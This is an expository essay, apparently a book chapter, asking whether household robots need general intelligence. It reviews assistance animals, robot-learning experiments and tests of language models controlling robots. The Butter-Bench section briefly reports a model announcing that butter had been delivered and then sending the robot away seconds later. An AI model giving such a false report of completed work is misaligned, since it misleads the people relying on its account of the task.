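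In 1979 the psychologist Mary Joan Willard placed a capuchin called Hellion with Robert Foster, a man paralysed from the shoulders down. Her organisation, Helping Hands, later placed well over a hundred monkeys. They fetched drinks and put in the straw, picked up dropped objects, turned pages, loaded discs into players, worked light switches and microwave ovens, and moved an arm that had slipped off a wheelchair. In the early programme, a monkey lived with a foster family for several years and then trained for months. Later monkeys typically trained for three to five years at the organisation's centre in Boston.

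The owner usually directed each job, often by aiming a mouth-held laser pointer at the object and giving a short command, and then rewarded the monkey with a treat. The owner therefore chose the goal, the object and much of the order of the steps. The monkey worked out how to reach the object, hold it and bring it back. Someone else had to feed and bathe the monkey and clean its cage, since the owner could not.

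Some of the failures were unrelated to dexterity. Capuchins bite, and the programme removed teeth from many of its monkeys to make them safer, which critics considered cruel. The American Veterinary Medical Association opposed using primates as assistance animals because of the animals' welfare, the risk of serious injury and the diseases they can pass to people. In 2011 new federal rules limited the definition of a service animal to dogs, with a separate provision for miniature horses, so people no longer had a right to bring an assistance monkey into shops and other public places.

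Helping Hands stopped placing monkeys around the start of the 2020s. It renamed itself Envisioning Access and now helps people with disabilities use technology. The welfare objections, the legal restrictions and the spread of devices that could do some of the same jobs all counted against the programme, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

Service dogs have lasted much better, although they have only a mouth and paws. They pick up keys and phones, tug on straps to open doors and fridges, press switches and pull off socks, and some unload washing machines. A volunteer typically raises the dog for more than a year, then professional trainers work with it for about six months or more, and finally it takes a short course with its new owner. It then works in a home, streets and shops it has never seen before, among people and objects that move. No robot has a comparable record in so many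 uncontrolled places.

Many dogs do not qualify for this work. Berns and colleagues followed 49 dogs that entered professional training in the United States after completing the puppy stage. Of these, 33 went on to work with a person, and the trainers released ten because of their behaviour. The dogs' jobs also depend on people adapting the home, for example by putting a strap on the fridge door. A dog unloading a washing machine pulls out whatever is there and drops it in a basket, while a person decides what to wash, what temperature to use and what to do with the laundry afterwards.

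These animals have some of the abilities needed to clear a table: balance, grasping, recognition and short practised sequences. They use them in real homes, with soft and breakable things, and with cognition far below the human level. This is good evidence that much of the physical side of housework does not need general intelligence, but poor evidence about the whole job, because in almost every case a person gave the instructions piece by piece and noticed when something had gone wrong.

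There seems to be no documented case of an animal that could enter a stranger's kitchen, take a request such as "clear up after dinner", work out what that involves and finish it to the owner's standard. Nor has any animal reliably cooked a meal from ingredients or done a household's laundry from basket to drawer. The capuchin's record is more telling because it had hands that most roboticists would want to copy. But a lack of motivation may limit it as much as a lack of intelligence. A monkey has no interest in a clean kitchen, gets bored and sometimes bites, and it cannot be programmed with a list of steps.

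## Robot experiments comparing narrow and broad training

Engineers can train two identical robots, one on a single chore and the other on hundreds, and count how often each succeeds at the same job. Biologists can't run this experiment on raccoons. If broad training makes a robot much better in unfamiliar homes, that supports the view that household robots mostly lack sensorimotor experience. If it helps only a little, that strengthens Greene's view that they lack human-level intelligence.

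Training on hundreds of chores takes a lot of data, so these comparisons are recent. Much of the earlier progress came from narrow controllers.

### Small networks for walking and for single tasks

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee and colleagues used simulation to train a four-legged robot to cross rough ground without cameras. A "teacher" network, which was given the exact shape of the ground, learned to walk first. A "student" network then learned to copy it using only the robot's sense of its own joints and motion. The simulated terrain became harder as the robot improved.

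The student's input covered the last two seconds of sensor readings. When the researchers cut this to 20 milliseconds, the robot did about as well on an even slope but much worse at steps, presumably because a robot that can't see a step has to remember what its foot has just hit. They also pushed the robot sideways for five seconds with a force of 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag, and it strayed 35.5% less from its course with the two-second input.

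Networks for walking can be very small. A four-legged robot usually has 12 motors, three per leg. A common layout takes in 48 sensor readings, passes them through layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and puts out 12 motor commands. Ignoring a few minor terms, it has

48 × 512 + 512 × 256 + 256 × 128 + 128 × 12 ≈ 190,000

parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A memory like the one in Lee's controller adds to this, but the total is still tiny beside the billions of parameters in a chatbot.

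Later controllers also use camera images. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Visual History*, note that two seconds of images cover much more ground when a robot is running than when it is moving slowly, so their controller weights past images according to the robot's current movement. It completed 41 of 45 simulated trials on nine types of terrain, and 23 of 25 real-world trials on a four-legged robot carrying a fixed arm.

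Small networks can also handle objects, one task at a time. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) taught a pair of cheap robot arms six fiddly tasks, including opening a condiment cup and slotting a battery into place. For each task, a person teleoperated the arms to record about ten minutes of demonstrations, and the researchers trained a new network of about 80 million parameters to imitate them. The robot succeeded in 80–90% of attempts at tasks such as the cup and the battery, but in only about 20% of attempts at threading a velcro cable tie.

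Errors accumulate when a robot learns by imitation. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that no demonstration included, where it is more likely to make another. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by having the network choose a sequence of movements, called a chunk, instead of one movement at a time. Suppose each choice has a 0.1% chance of starting an error the robot can't undo. At 50 commands a second, a 20-second task takes 1,000 choices, and the chance of finishing is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the network chooses 100 commands at once, it makes only 10 choices, and the chance rises to 99%. The real gain is smaller, because two seconds of movement are harder to choose correctly than one command, and the robot can't react in the middle of a chunk.

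Most later manipulation systems use chunks. The original method needs little computing power, and *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) adapts it to an entry-level robot computer with 8 GB of memory, less than many laptops have.

### Why walking came first

Walking controllers learned to cope with unfamiliar ground, while manipulation controllers mostly worked only with the table and objects they had trained on. One reason is that walking is easier to practise in simulation. The balance controller in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, for instance, has about 10 million parameters and trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. The company randomly varied the physics so that the real floor would be one more variation. A towel or a roll of sticky tape is much harder to simulate well enough for this to work.

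A simulator can also score walking automatically, checking millions of times whether the robot stays upright and follows the requested speed and direction. Tidying a room is harder to score, because someone first has to decide what counts as properly tidied.

The third difference is the kind of variety each robot faces. Mud, grass and gravel differ, but they all push back on a walking robot's feet. A household robot has to grip a sponge, a fork and a bag of flour differently, and do something different with each. A walking robot can also stumble and carry on, while a robot that drops a wine glass has failed and left a mess to clean up.

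None of these reasons involves intelligence. They are consistent with the experiments in which cats without a forebrain walked on a treadmill, but they also mean that success in walking is weak evidence about the rest of housework.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Ten minutes of demonstrations can't give a manipulation network the range of experience it needs to work on more than one table. A vision-language-action model (VLA) typically gets some of that experience by starting from a vision-language model, which has already been trained on images and text from the web. Engineers then train it further on recordings of robots.

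*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a recent example, a model that the Californian company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. When a person gives the robot an instruction, the model works as follows.

1. Up to four cameras supply images, including some from the past few seconds. A vision encoder converts each image into lists of numbers called tokens.
2. The model also converts the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints into tokens.
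3. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters processes all these tokens together. This is where "the white plate" in the instruction becomes linked to a particular part of the picture.
4. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses the result to produce the next 50 commands for the arms. On most of the company's robots, this is one second of movement.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new chunk based on newer images. A simple feedback loop, of the kind that corrects a hand's position, keeps the joints on course.

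During training, engineers adjust the parameters to make the recorded movements more probable. Formally, they look for the policy π that maximises the average of

log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | recent observations, C),

where aₜ to aₜ₊ₕ are the commands in the recorded chunk and C is the context, which consists of the instruction and anything else the model receives about the job.

The action expert starts with random numbers and corrects them in five rounds until they form a sensible movement. This helps when demonstrations of the same task differ. Suppose a cup stands between the robot's hand and a plate, and half of the people who recorded demonstrations went around it to the left while the other half went to the right. A network that learned only the average movement would drive the hand into the cup. Starting from random numbers lets the network produce one of the two routes instead.

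Speed is another difficulty, because large networks take longer to run. The company Figure therefore divided its first Helix model into a slow part and a fast part. According to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, an outside summary, the slow part has about 7 billion parameters and interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It passes its result, a list of numbers, to a fast part with 80 million parameters. Figure's *Helix* explains that the fast part turns these numbers into precise movements of the upper body 200 times a second. If a glass moves unexpectedly, the hand can respond before the slow part has processed the change.

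Helix 02, the next version, added legs, palm cameras, touch sensors in the fingertips, and the balance controller trained in simulation. The Decoder reports that a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a demonstration, performing 61 actions in four minutes without human help. But Figure had trained it on data from the place where it would work, so the demonstration is little evidence of how well it would do in other kitchens.

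The slow part of Helix supplied information about the scene and the goal, much as the rats' motor cortex supplied information about which light was on. It did not have to reason step by step in words, so the split between slow and fast parts need not be a split between reasoning and reflexes. Language models that direct robots by writing out plans are a separate kind of system.

### Toyota's controlled comparison

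A VLA differs from Zhao's networks in size, design and data, so comparing them does not show how much broad training contributes. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) kept the design fixed and changed the training. The team pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 tasks of its own. It then fine-tuned each model, training it further on one task, and compared it with a model trained only on that task.

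The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, model and conditions. In simulation, they ran 200 for most of the equivalent combinations. The people scoring the real trials did not know which model was running. For each starting arrangement of objects, the researchers tested the models in random order, using a camera overlay to return the objects to the same positions between attempts. This is much more careful than most robot tests. Even so, if a robot's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over 50 trials can easily fall anywhere between 36% and 64%, and a demonstration based on five trials is even less reliable.

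On average, the pretrained and fine-tuned models did better than the narrow ones. In simulation, the gap was larger when the researchers changed the conditions from those in training. The broader model was clearly better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks in familiar conditions and on 10 of 16 in changed conditions.

The team also tried five long tasks that were absent from the pretraining data, such as coring an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. Pretraining clearly raised the real robot's success rate on two of the five and helped it get further through the task on four. The narrow model never set a breakfast table completely, even after training on all the demonstrations of that task. A pretrained model got further on average with 15% of those demonstrations.

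Without fine-tuning, however, the broadly pretrained model did no better than a narrow model on any of the real tasks, and sometimes did worse. The researchers later found an error in how they had prepared the pretrained model's data, which might explain part of this. The fine-tuned robot also failed to move from its starting position in almost half of its simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down.

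The experiment took place in Toyota's laboratory and in simulation, not in homes. The researchers also evaluated only one trained copy of each model, so the statistics don't account for chance differences between training runs. Still, the experiment is good evidence that practicing other tasks makes a robot better at a given task and greatly reduces the data needed to learn it. Both models had the same design, so this gain came from varied practice alone.

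### π0.5 in three unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, rather than agility or dexterity. The company trained π0.5 on recordings from homes, recordings from other types of robot, images and text from the web, and descriptions that divide a chore into smaller steps. It then tested the robot in three homes that were not in the training data, on chores such as cleaning the kitchen and making the bed.

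According to *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, an explainer about the model, the robot completed some of these long chores, planned its own steps and recovered from some of its mistakes. The explainer puts the success of earlier vision-language-action models (VLAs) in an unfamiliar kitchen at essentially zero. It also notes that three homes are too few to show that the robot could work in any home.

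The company also ran ablations, retraining the model without one type of data to see how much that type mattered. According to the explainer, performance fell sharply without data from other robots or without the descriptions of steps. Removing questions and answers about web images made almost no difference, although Physical Intelligence found that web data helped the robot handle kinds of objects missing from the robot data. The company also reports that after training on data from about 100 homes and other environments, the model did nearly as well in a new place as a model trained there.

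These results suggest that the robot needed varied practice more than general knowledge to clean an unfamiliar kitchen. But VLAs usually start from a vision-language model that has already learned a great deal from the web, and leaving web data out of later training does not remove that knowledge. The ablation therefore can't show how well the robot would have done with no knowledge from text or web images.

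### π0.7, a shirt and an air fryer

The same company trained π0.7 on an even wider mixture of data that included failed attempts. Training on failures would normally teach a robot to repeat them. To prevent this, Ai and colleagues labelled the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot works, its instructions specify a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

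The single model, π0.7, matched the company's specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and it processed more boxes and mixed laundry per hour. It needed no fine-tuning for those tasks, whereas Toyota's broad model had needed fine-tuning to beat its narrow ones. However, π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of the specialists at work. When the researchers left out all recordings of the company's earlier models, π0.7 got worse, especially in speed. The broad model therefore relied on narrow training, combining the results of many narrow training runs in one network.

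Ai and colleagues tested the robot in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, asking it to follow sequences of three to six instructions. They report a high overall success rate, well above that of π0.5. They also tried unusual requests such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup." This request doesn't name the spoon, so the robot has to connect soup with spoons, which is the kind of knowledge that pretraining on text and images can supply.

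In the shirt-folding experiment, the model was trained on data from other robots folding clothes, and it folded a T-shirt on a robot for which it had no folding data. This robot has two UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier than those on most of the company's robots and stand at the sides of the table rather than along one edge. The movements that fold a shirt on the lighter robots don't work well on this one.

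Ai and colleagues report that the robot did about as well as expert operators who were teleoperating the same arms and trying the task for the first time. This is impressive transfer to a new body, but operators improve with practice, so their first attempts are a fairly low standard. The task was also not new to the model.

Loading a sweet potato into an air fryer comes closer to an unfamiliar task. A person coached the robot through it with spoken-style instructions, one step at a time. The researchers used the same method for toasting a bagel, which was missing from the training data. One of those instructions was to grasp and turn the bottom right knob with the right gripper.

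The researchers then used the coaching to fine-tune a second copy of the model, which produces the next instruction based on the scene, the job and the steps already taken. This copy can replace the coach, so the robot can do the task alone.

During coaching, the person supplies the goal, the order of the steps and some knowledge of how the appliance works. The robot has to find the knob and turn it. Owners divided the work with their capuchins in much the same way, except the robot could keep the list of steps afterwards. An owner could teach the robot to use a new appliance this way without recording new movements, which would be useful in a home. But coaching doesn't show that the robot could work out how to use an air fryer from a request for a baked potato.

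All the π0.5 and π0.7 results are claims by a company about its own models.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure reported a larger test on 17 September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), said the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and used its humanoid robots there without any new training. He posted about four hours of video. The robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, tidied toys in living rooms, folded towels and made beds.

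Figure tested Helix 2.5 on familiar chores in new homes with new objects. It had pretrained the model on Index, its collection of recordings of human behaviour, and then fine-tuned a separate version for each chore with data from other places. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the test rules. Figure set aside the test objects before the experiments and used an AI model, followed by human review, to check that none appeared in the fine-tuning data. It fixed the scoring rules in advance and used the same version of the model for a given chore in every home. The robot got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure.

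For comparison, Figure trained other models with the same design and fine-tuning data but without Index. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, copies the counts from Figure's chart.

| Chore | What the robot had to do | With Index pretraining | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | Put all 13–15 scattered toys in a basket, within a minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
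| Towels | Fold all four towels and put them in a basket, within three minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Bed | Put two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place and smooth the duvet, within a minute per pillow and per side | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. The difference between the two sets of models is far too large to be due to chance. The robot made several attempts in each home, so the attempts were not fully independent, and the 56% is less certain than it would be with 420 independent trials.

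The strict scoring exaggerates how much better the pretrained robot was at each movement. Suppose the robot has the same independent chance p of putting away each of 14 toys. Its chance of clearing the room is p¹⁴. A 40% success rate then requires p to be about 94%, and a 5% rate requires about 81%. Pretraining therefore made the robot eight times as likely to clear the room, but perhaps only about 1.2 times as likely to put away any given toy.

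The same calculation makes the failures look less serious. An owner who came home to 13 toys in the basket and one under the sofa would probably be quite happy. Other failures are worse, since some may be cases where a person had to stop the robot.

The Chinese outlet Tencent Tech reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* that Helix 2.5 needed half as much fine-tuning data as Helix 02 to reach a similar success rate at the same chore, even though Figure had collected the Helix 02 data in the place where it tested the robot. Tencent Tech also reports that Figure pretrained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the models' error in predicting the robot's next movement by an amount Figure could forecast accurately.

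A lower prediction error does not necessarily mean the robot will finish more chores, and the experiment did not vary the size of the model. But if the trend continues, collecting more recordings is a plausible way for the company to improve its robot.

These are also company claims, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has peer-reviewed them. It adds that a household product would have to finish its tasks almost every time and work safely around children, pets and hot appliances. Figure itself says it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

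### What a random start shows about language

Helix 02 started from a vision-language model, so it had learned from text and web images before it learned to move. Helix 2.5 reportedly started from random parameters and learned only from Index before fine-tuning. If that is right, the robot tidied rooms and folded towels in unfamiliar homes without first learning from web text.

This is some of the best evidence so far that broad sensorimotor competence does not have to be built on top of a language model. It also counts against the argument that variety itself requires human-level intelligence. The robot encountered 30 different arrangements of furniture, floors and bedding, and a model without general intelligence handled many of them.

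However, Figure fine-tuned each version of the model for a single chore, so the robot did not have to work out what anyone wanted. None of the trials tested a request like "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", let alone one about which plates to leave in the cupboard. A model that has never learned from text may be quite bad at such requests.

Recordings of people also contain knowledge about the world, even if nobody describes it. For example, people put pillows at the head of the bed and don't fold towels on a wet floor. A network trained to predict what people do next can learn some of these habits without any concept of sleep or damp. Helix 2.5 therefore suggests that a home robot can get enough world knowledge for some chores by imitating people. It doesn't show that the robot can do without that knowledge.

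The comparison also does not show that language pretraining is useless, because Figure compared pretraining on Index data with no pretraining. To test whether language pretraining helps, researchers could train two models on the same Index data, one starting from random parameters and the other from a vision-language model. Helix 02 cannot serve as the second model because its training data also differed.

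Other research gives robot data a larger role. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), another study by Physical Intelligence, added recordings of people to a robot's training. This nearly doubled performance in situations missing from the robot data, but only if the model had already trained on a wide enough range of robot tasks. In a post on the study, Physical Intelligence explains that the model represented humans and robots separately at first, and that these representations overlapped more as the robot data became more varied.

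Figure, by contrast, put the human data first. The two results may be compatible, because Figure has far more recordings and its robot is shaped more like a person.

### Generalisation or recombination

Some people doubt that any of these robots generalise. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, reports in its headline that others in the industry say Figure's model cannot generalise at all. A common argument for this view is that a model with enough data has already seen something like every part of the job, such as a low table, a thick towel or a bed against a wall, so a home that seems new is only a new combination of familiar parts.

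The experiments can't rule this out. Ai and colleagues admit that their training data is so broad that it's hard to say how new a test instruction is, so they deliberately wrote odd ones. Figure answers that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, but that could still be a lot of practice. According to Tencent Tech, Index now grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, 1.9% of a single day's recordings would be about 950 hours, enough for a person to get very good at making beds.

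The objection matters if the results are meant to show general intelligence. Recombination is weak evidence of that, because the definition requires learning and reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of problem. The objection matters less for housework, where recombination could be most of what a robot needs. An unfamiliar kitchen usually contains ordinary cups in an unfamiliar cupboard, and a robot that combines what it has learned about cups and cupboards will get the washing-up done. Human cleaners presumably also do a good deal of their work by recombining what they know.

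Cases are harder when their familiar parts lead the robot to the wrong action. In Figure's tidying test, the robot always had to put every toy in the basket, so the test did not measure whether it could tell a scattered pile of bricks from a castle that a child was still building.

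## Tests with a general intelligence controlling the robot

If general intelligence is enough for housework, a robot controlled by a general intelligence should be able to keep house. Researchers don't agree that any machine is an AGI yet, so nobody can test this directly. But people have general intelligence and can control robots remotely, so they can stand in for an AGI. Language models are a weaker substitute, since they reason well about many things but have little or no experience of moving a body.

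### A person in a headset

During teleoperation, a person watches the robot's camera images on a screen or headset and controls its motors through movements or commands. The operator knows what a dishwasher is for and why a knife shouldn't stand point-up in the basket. If the chore still goes badly, the likely causes are the robot's body, its sensors, the delay in the connection and the operator's lack of practice.

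Let S be the success rate at some chore. The shortfall of an autonomous robot then has two parts:

S(own hands) − S(autonomous) = [S(own hands) − S(teleoperated)] + [S(teleoperated) − S(autonomous)].

When a person does a task by teleoperating a robot instead of using their own hands, the loss in performance comes from working through the machine. The further loss when the robot works autonomously comes from not having a person in control, and only this second loss is clearly about intelligence or skill.

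In October 2025 Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal published a trial of NEO, a humanoid household robot made by 1X. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot, and Fortune (2025) confirms that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously. NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher, according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). DroneXL (2025) reports that it also took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to load three glasses and some dishes.

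Most people would probably fetch the bottle by hand in ten seconds and load those dishes in under a minute. That would make NEO at least five times slower, even with a person controlling it. According to The Shortcut's *Neo 1X is a humanoid robot that’ll try to do the housework*, the trial took place at 1X's headquarters, where the company could choose a good operator and a good connection.

Some of the slowness may be deliberate. Fortune describes NEO as soft-bodied and slow-moving, which makes sense for a machine that shares a house with people. Video delay may also make a careful operator slow down. If the images arrive a fifth of a second late and the robot's hand is moving at half a metre per second, the hand is 10 cm from where the operator sees it. We can't tell from one press visit how much each cause contributed. But NEO did load the dishwasher and fold the garment, so its body was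 capable of both tasks.

People teleoperating Zhao and colleagues' cheap robot arms could thread a velcro cable tie, but the network trained on recordings of their demonstrations usually failed. Since the arms were capable of the task, the problem was the learned controller.

The effect of practice on operators' performance is harder to assess. Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 only with operators' first attempts, and nobody seems to have published a controlled study that follows operators through weeks of housework. 1X may have the data, since its operators' work also trains NEO's neural network, as Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains.

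Many people would take remote work at low wages, so if a human mind and a present-day robot body were enough for housework, we might expect teleoperated housekeepers to be common. They are rare, though companies have tried. HeraldNet's *Robots are coming, but with humans at the controls* describes a household robot from the company Prosper that gamers in the Philippines steer through headsets. The rarity of such services is only weak evidence that the bodies aren't good enough, because the robots are also expensive, each one occupies an operator while it works, and customers have to let a stranger see inside their home.

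### Language models at the motors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, ran the broadest recent test of such models as robot controllers. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from five providers control of several robot bodies, most of them simulated. Depending on the test, a model had to choose the force at every joint, write a program to do so, train a small network by trial and error, or give simple commands to a ready-made policy. The scores depended on the method of control as much as on the model.

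The task closest to housework used a simulated arm in kitchen scenes, with jobs such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received images and force readings and replied with seven numbers that set the hand's next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of its attempts, and many models completed none. Newer models reached, touched and grasped the right object more often than older ones, though.

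Legs were harder to control, and no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. Language models would be 200 to 400 times too slow to control legs directly anyway, because balancing takes about 83 commands a second and a model takes 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce one. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models worked out each leg command, so the scores are an upper bound on what the models could do in real time.

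The language models did far better when a pretrained policy handled the movement. In one experiment, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct proposed each arm movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On 40 standard tasks, every language model did much better than it had alone, but worse than MolmoAct did without a supervisor. Mythos Preview fell further below MolmoAct's score than two older Claude models did, because it changed or replaced good proposals too often.

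Berman and colleagues added three tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Several supervisors did better on these than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a fair share of its attempts. Each model made only 36 attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, it makes sense that general knowledge interfered with tasks the policy could already do and helped with those it couldn't. A home robot might therefore do best with a reasoner that mostly leaves control of the arm to the policy, provided that the reasoner can detect whether the policy is able to do the task.

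The Decoder reports a similar conclusion from CaP-X, a study of language models that write robot-control programs. The models failed without building blocks designed by people. When the researchers trained a small model by rewarding programs that worked in simulation, its success rate at stacking simulated cubes rose from 4% to 44%, and it reached 76% on a real robot arm. They propose using language models to order the steps and recover from mistakes, and trained policies to control the fine movement.

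These scores will soon be out of date. Phillip Isola of MIT writes in *Robot-Use Agents* that the old objections to language models as controllers, that they are slow and have poor spatial sense and weak physical understanding, are starting to matter less with Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra. Both are newer than any model in Anthropic's test. He also says that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than those with dedicated software.

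### Knowing where things are

When a model fails to get a plate to the stove, it could have moved the hand badly or not known where the plate was. Berman and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving the models extra tools. One was a cursor that the model could place on any point in the hand camera's image to get the name and distance of the object there. On ten of the kitchen tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. The arm and the commands were the same, so more than a quarter of the earlier failures came from not knowing where things were.

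A compass reading similarly improved every model's score when the models steered a four-legged robot. Colour maps of distance, which contain much more information, barely helped with the arm or the four-legged robot. The models seem to have benefited more from a few definite facts about position than from a richer picture.

Anthropic also ran some of these tests on a real robot dog. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin and classed it as safely to the left of the cross marking the centre of its camera image, but the dog walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and steered the dog towards the door. None of the models could steer the dog once around the office corridors. They missed turnings, or treated a turn as complete when the dog hadn't turned.

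The dog's own software handled the walking, so these failures weren't caused by poor balance. They don't look much like failures of reasoning in the everyday sense either, since letting the models reason for longer made little difference on most tasks and sometimes lowered the score. The main exception was Mythos Preview when steering the simulated dog, which scored between 40 and 54 out of 100 depending on the reasoning setting. A rat or a bee has far less general knowledge but probably wouldn't have lost track of which way it was facing.

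### Fetching a beach ball

In an earlier experiment, in August 2025, Anthropic split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a robot dog bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. Only one team could use Claude. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks both completed. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the dog and reading its sensors.

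People steering the dog with the manufacturer's controller could nudge the ball home after some practice. Neither team managed to write a program that did it autonomously. Team Claude came closest. Its dog found the ball, walked to it and pushed it around, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took under ten minutes on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. It then failed at the same point as the human teams, because its program moved the robot dog behind the ball but knocked the ball too roughly.

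The people who wrote programs to control the robot dog failed, as Claude did. Those who succeeded watched the ball and corrected the dog with their thumbs, using the same kind of feedback that tightens a hand around a slipping glass. People lose most of the advantage of this feedback when they have to write it into code. A researcher with more robotics experience later programmed the task successfully, and Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably do it too, given more time and better supporting software.

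### Planning with the movement taken out

The company Andon Labs designed *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) so that movement would hardly matter. The test used a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms. Standard software mapped the office, avoided obstacles and drove the robot to any point on the map. The language model could give coordinates, turn the robot, take photographs and exchange messages with people. Its overall job was to deliver butter, and the researchers split this job into tasks to see where the model went wrong. Each of six models tried each task five times.

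Three people operated the Butter-Bench robot through a web page, using the same commands as the language model. They didn't know the tasks or the layout of the office in advance. This makes Butter-Bench, unlike the NEO trial, a controlled comparison between people and a language model operating the same robot.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
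| Work out which package holds butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Across all the tasks, people averaged 95% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%. With only five attempts at each task, the differences between individual models could easily be chance, but the gap between people and models is much too wide for that. In the formula above, the gap between teleoperation and autonomy was 55 percentage points, and working through the machine barely reduced people's performance.

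Some of the models' mistakes were spatial. When the robot could move only four metres at a time, models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, through the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed the 60% score to luck, because the robot sometimes drifted around the corner after repeated failures. In another run, Claude Opus 4.1 guessed the right bag but then turned the robot to get a better look, lost sight of the packages and gave up.

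Other mistakes involved people. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, presumably with the butter still on the tray. No model detected that the person who had asked for the butter was away from their desk. These mistakes fall within the layers of housework for which there is the least evidence from animals. They also involve the kind of understanding that Greene thought a home robot would need, although a robot could presumably learn to wait at a desk without being able to do much else.

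One failure falls between planning and movement. A model steered the wheeled robot towards the stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. Even then, a model could drive the robot off the edge while approaching the stairs to photograph them for a warning. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could list every such fact about a more complicated robot in advance, which is the same problem Dennett raised with the midnight snack.

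Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model with extra training for reasoning about physical space, scored 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. It asked so many questions that it failed three full deliveries. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that the extra training did not improve performance on Butter-Bench. That conclusion may be too strong, because Google doesn't say which Gemini model received the training, and the response times suggest it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is smaller and faster than Pro. A fair test would compare the same model before and after the training.

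The models are all from 2025, and current models would probably score much higher. The human result should stay relevant for longer. It shows that the robot's sensors and commands were sufficient for the job, so the models' mistakes came from misunderstanding the office or the people in it. But the tasks didn't require gripping anything. Sharrock and colleagues note that Figure used a fairly small language model in its Helix robot, and they infer that better reasoning isn't yet what limits demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher. They think better reasoning will matter more once the arms improve.

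### Would an AGI quickly master a new body?

People learn to operate machines that none of their ancestors had, such as cars, excavators and drones. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is among those who argue from this that an AGI would learn to operate robots quickly. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People learn to operate an unfamiliar machine passably in hours and well in months.
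2. They do this with the same general ability to learn that they use for other things.
3. An AGI would have that ability too.
4. So an AGI would learn to operate a household robot within months, and its makers could then copy the skill to every robot of that type.

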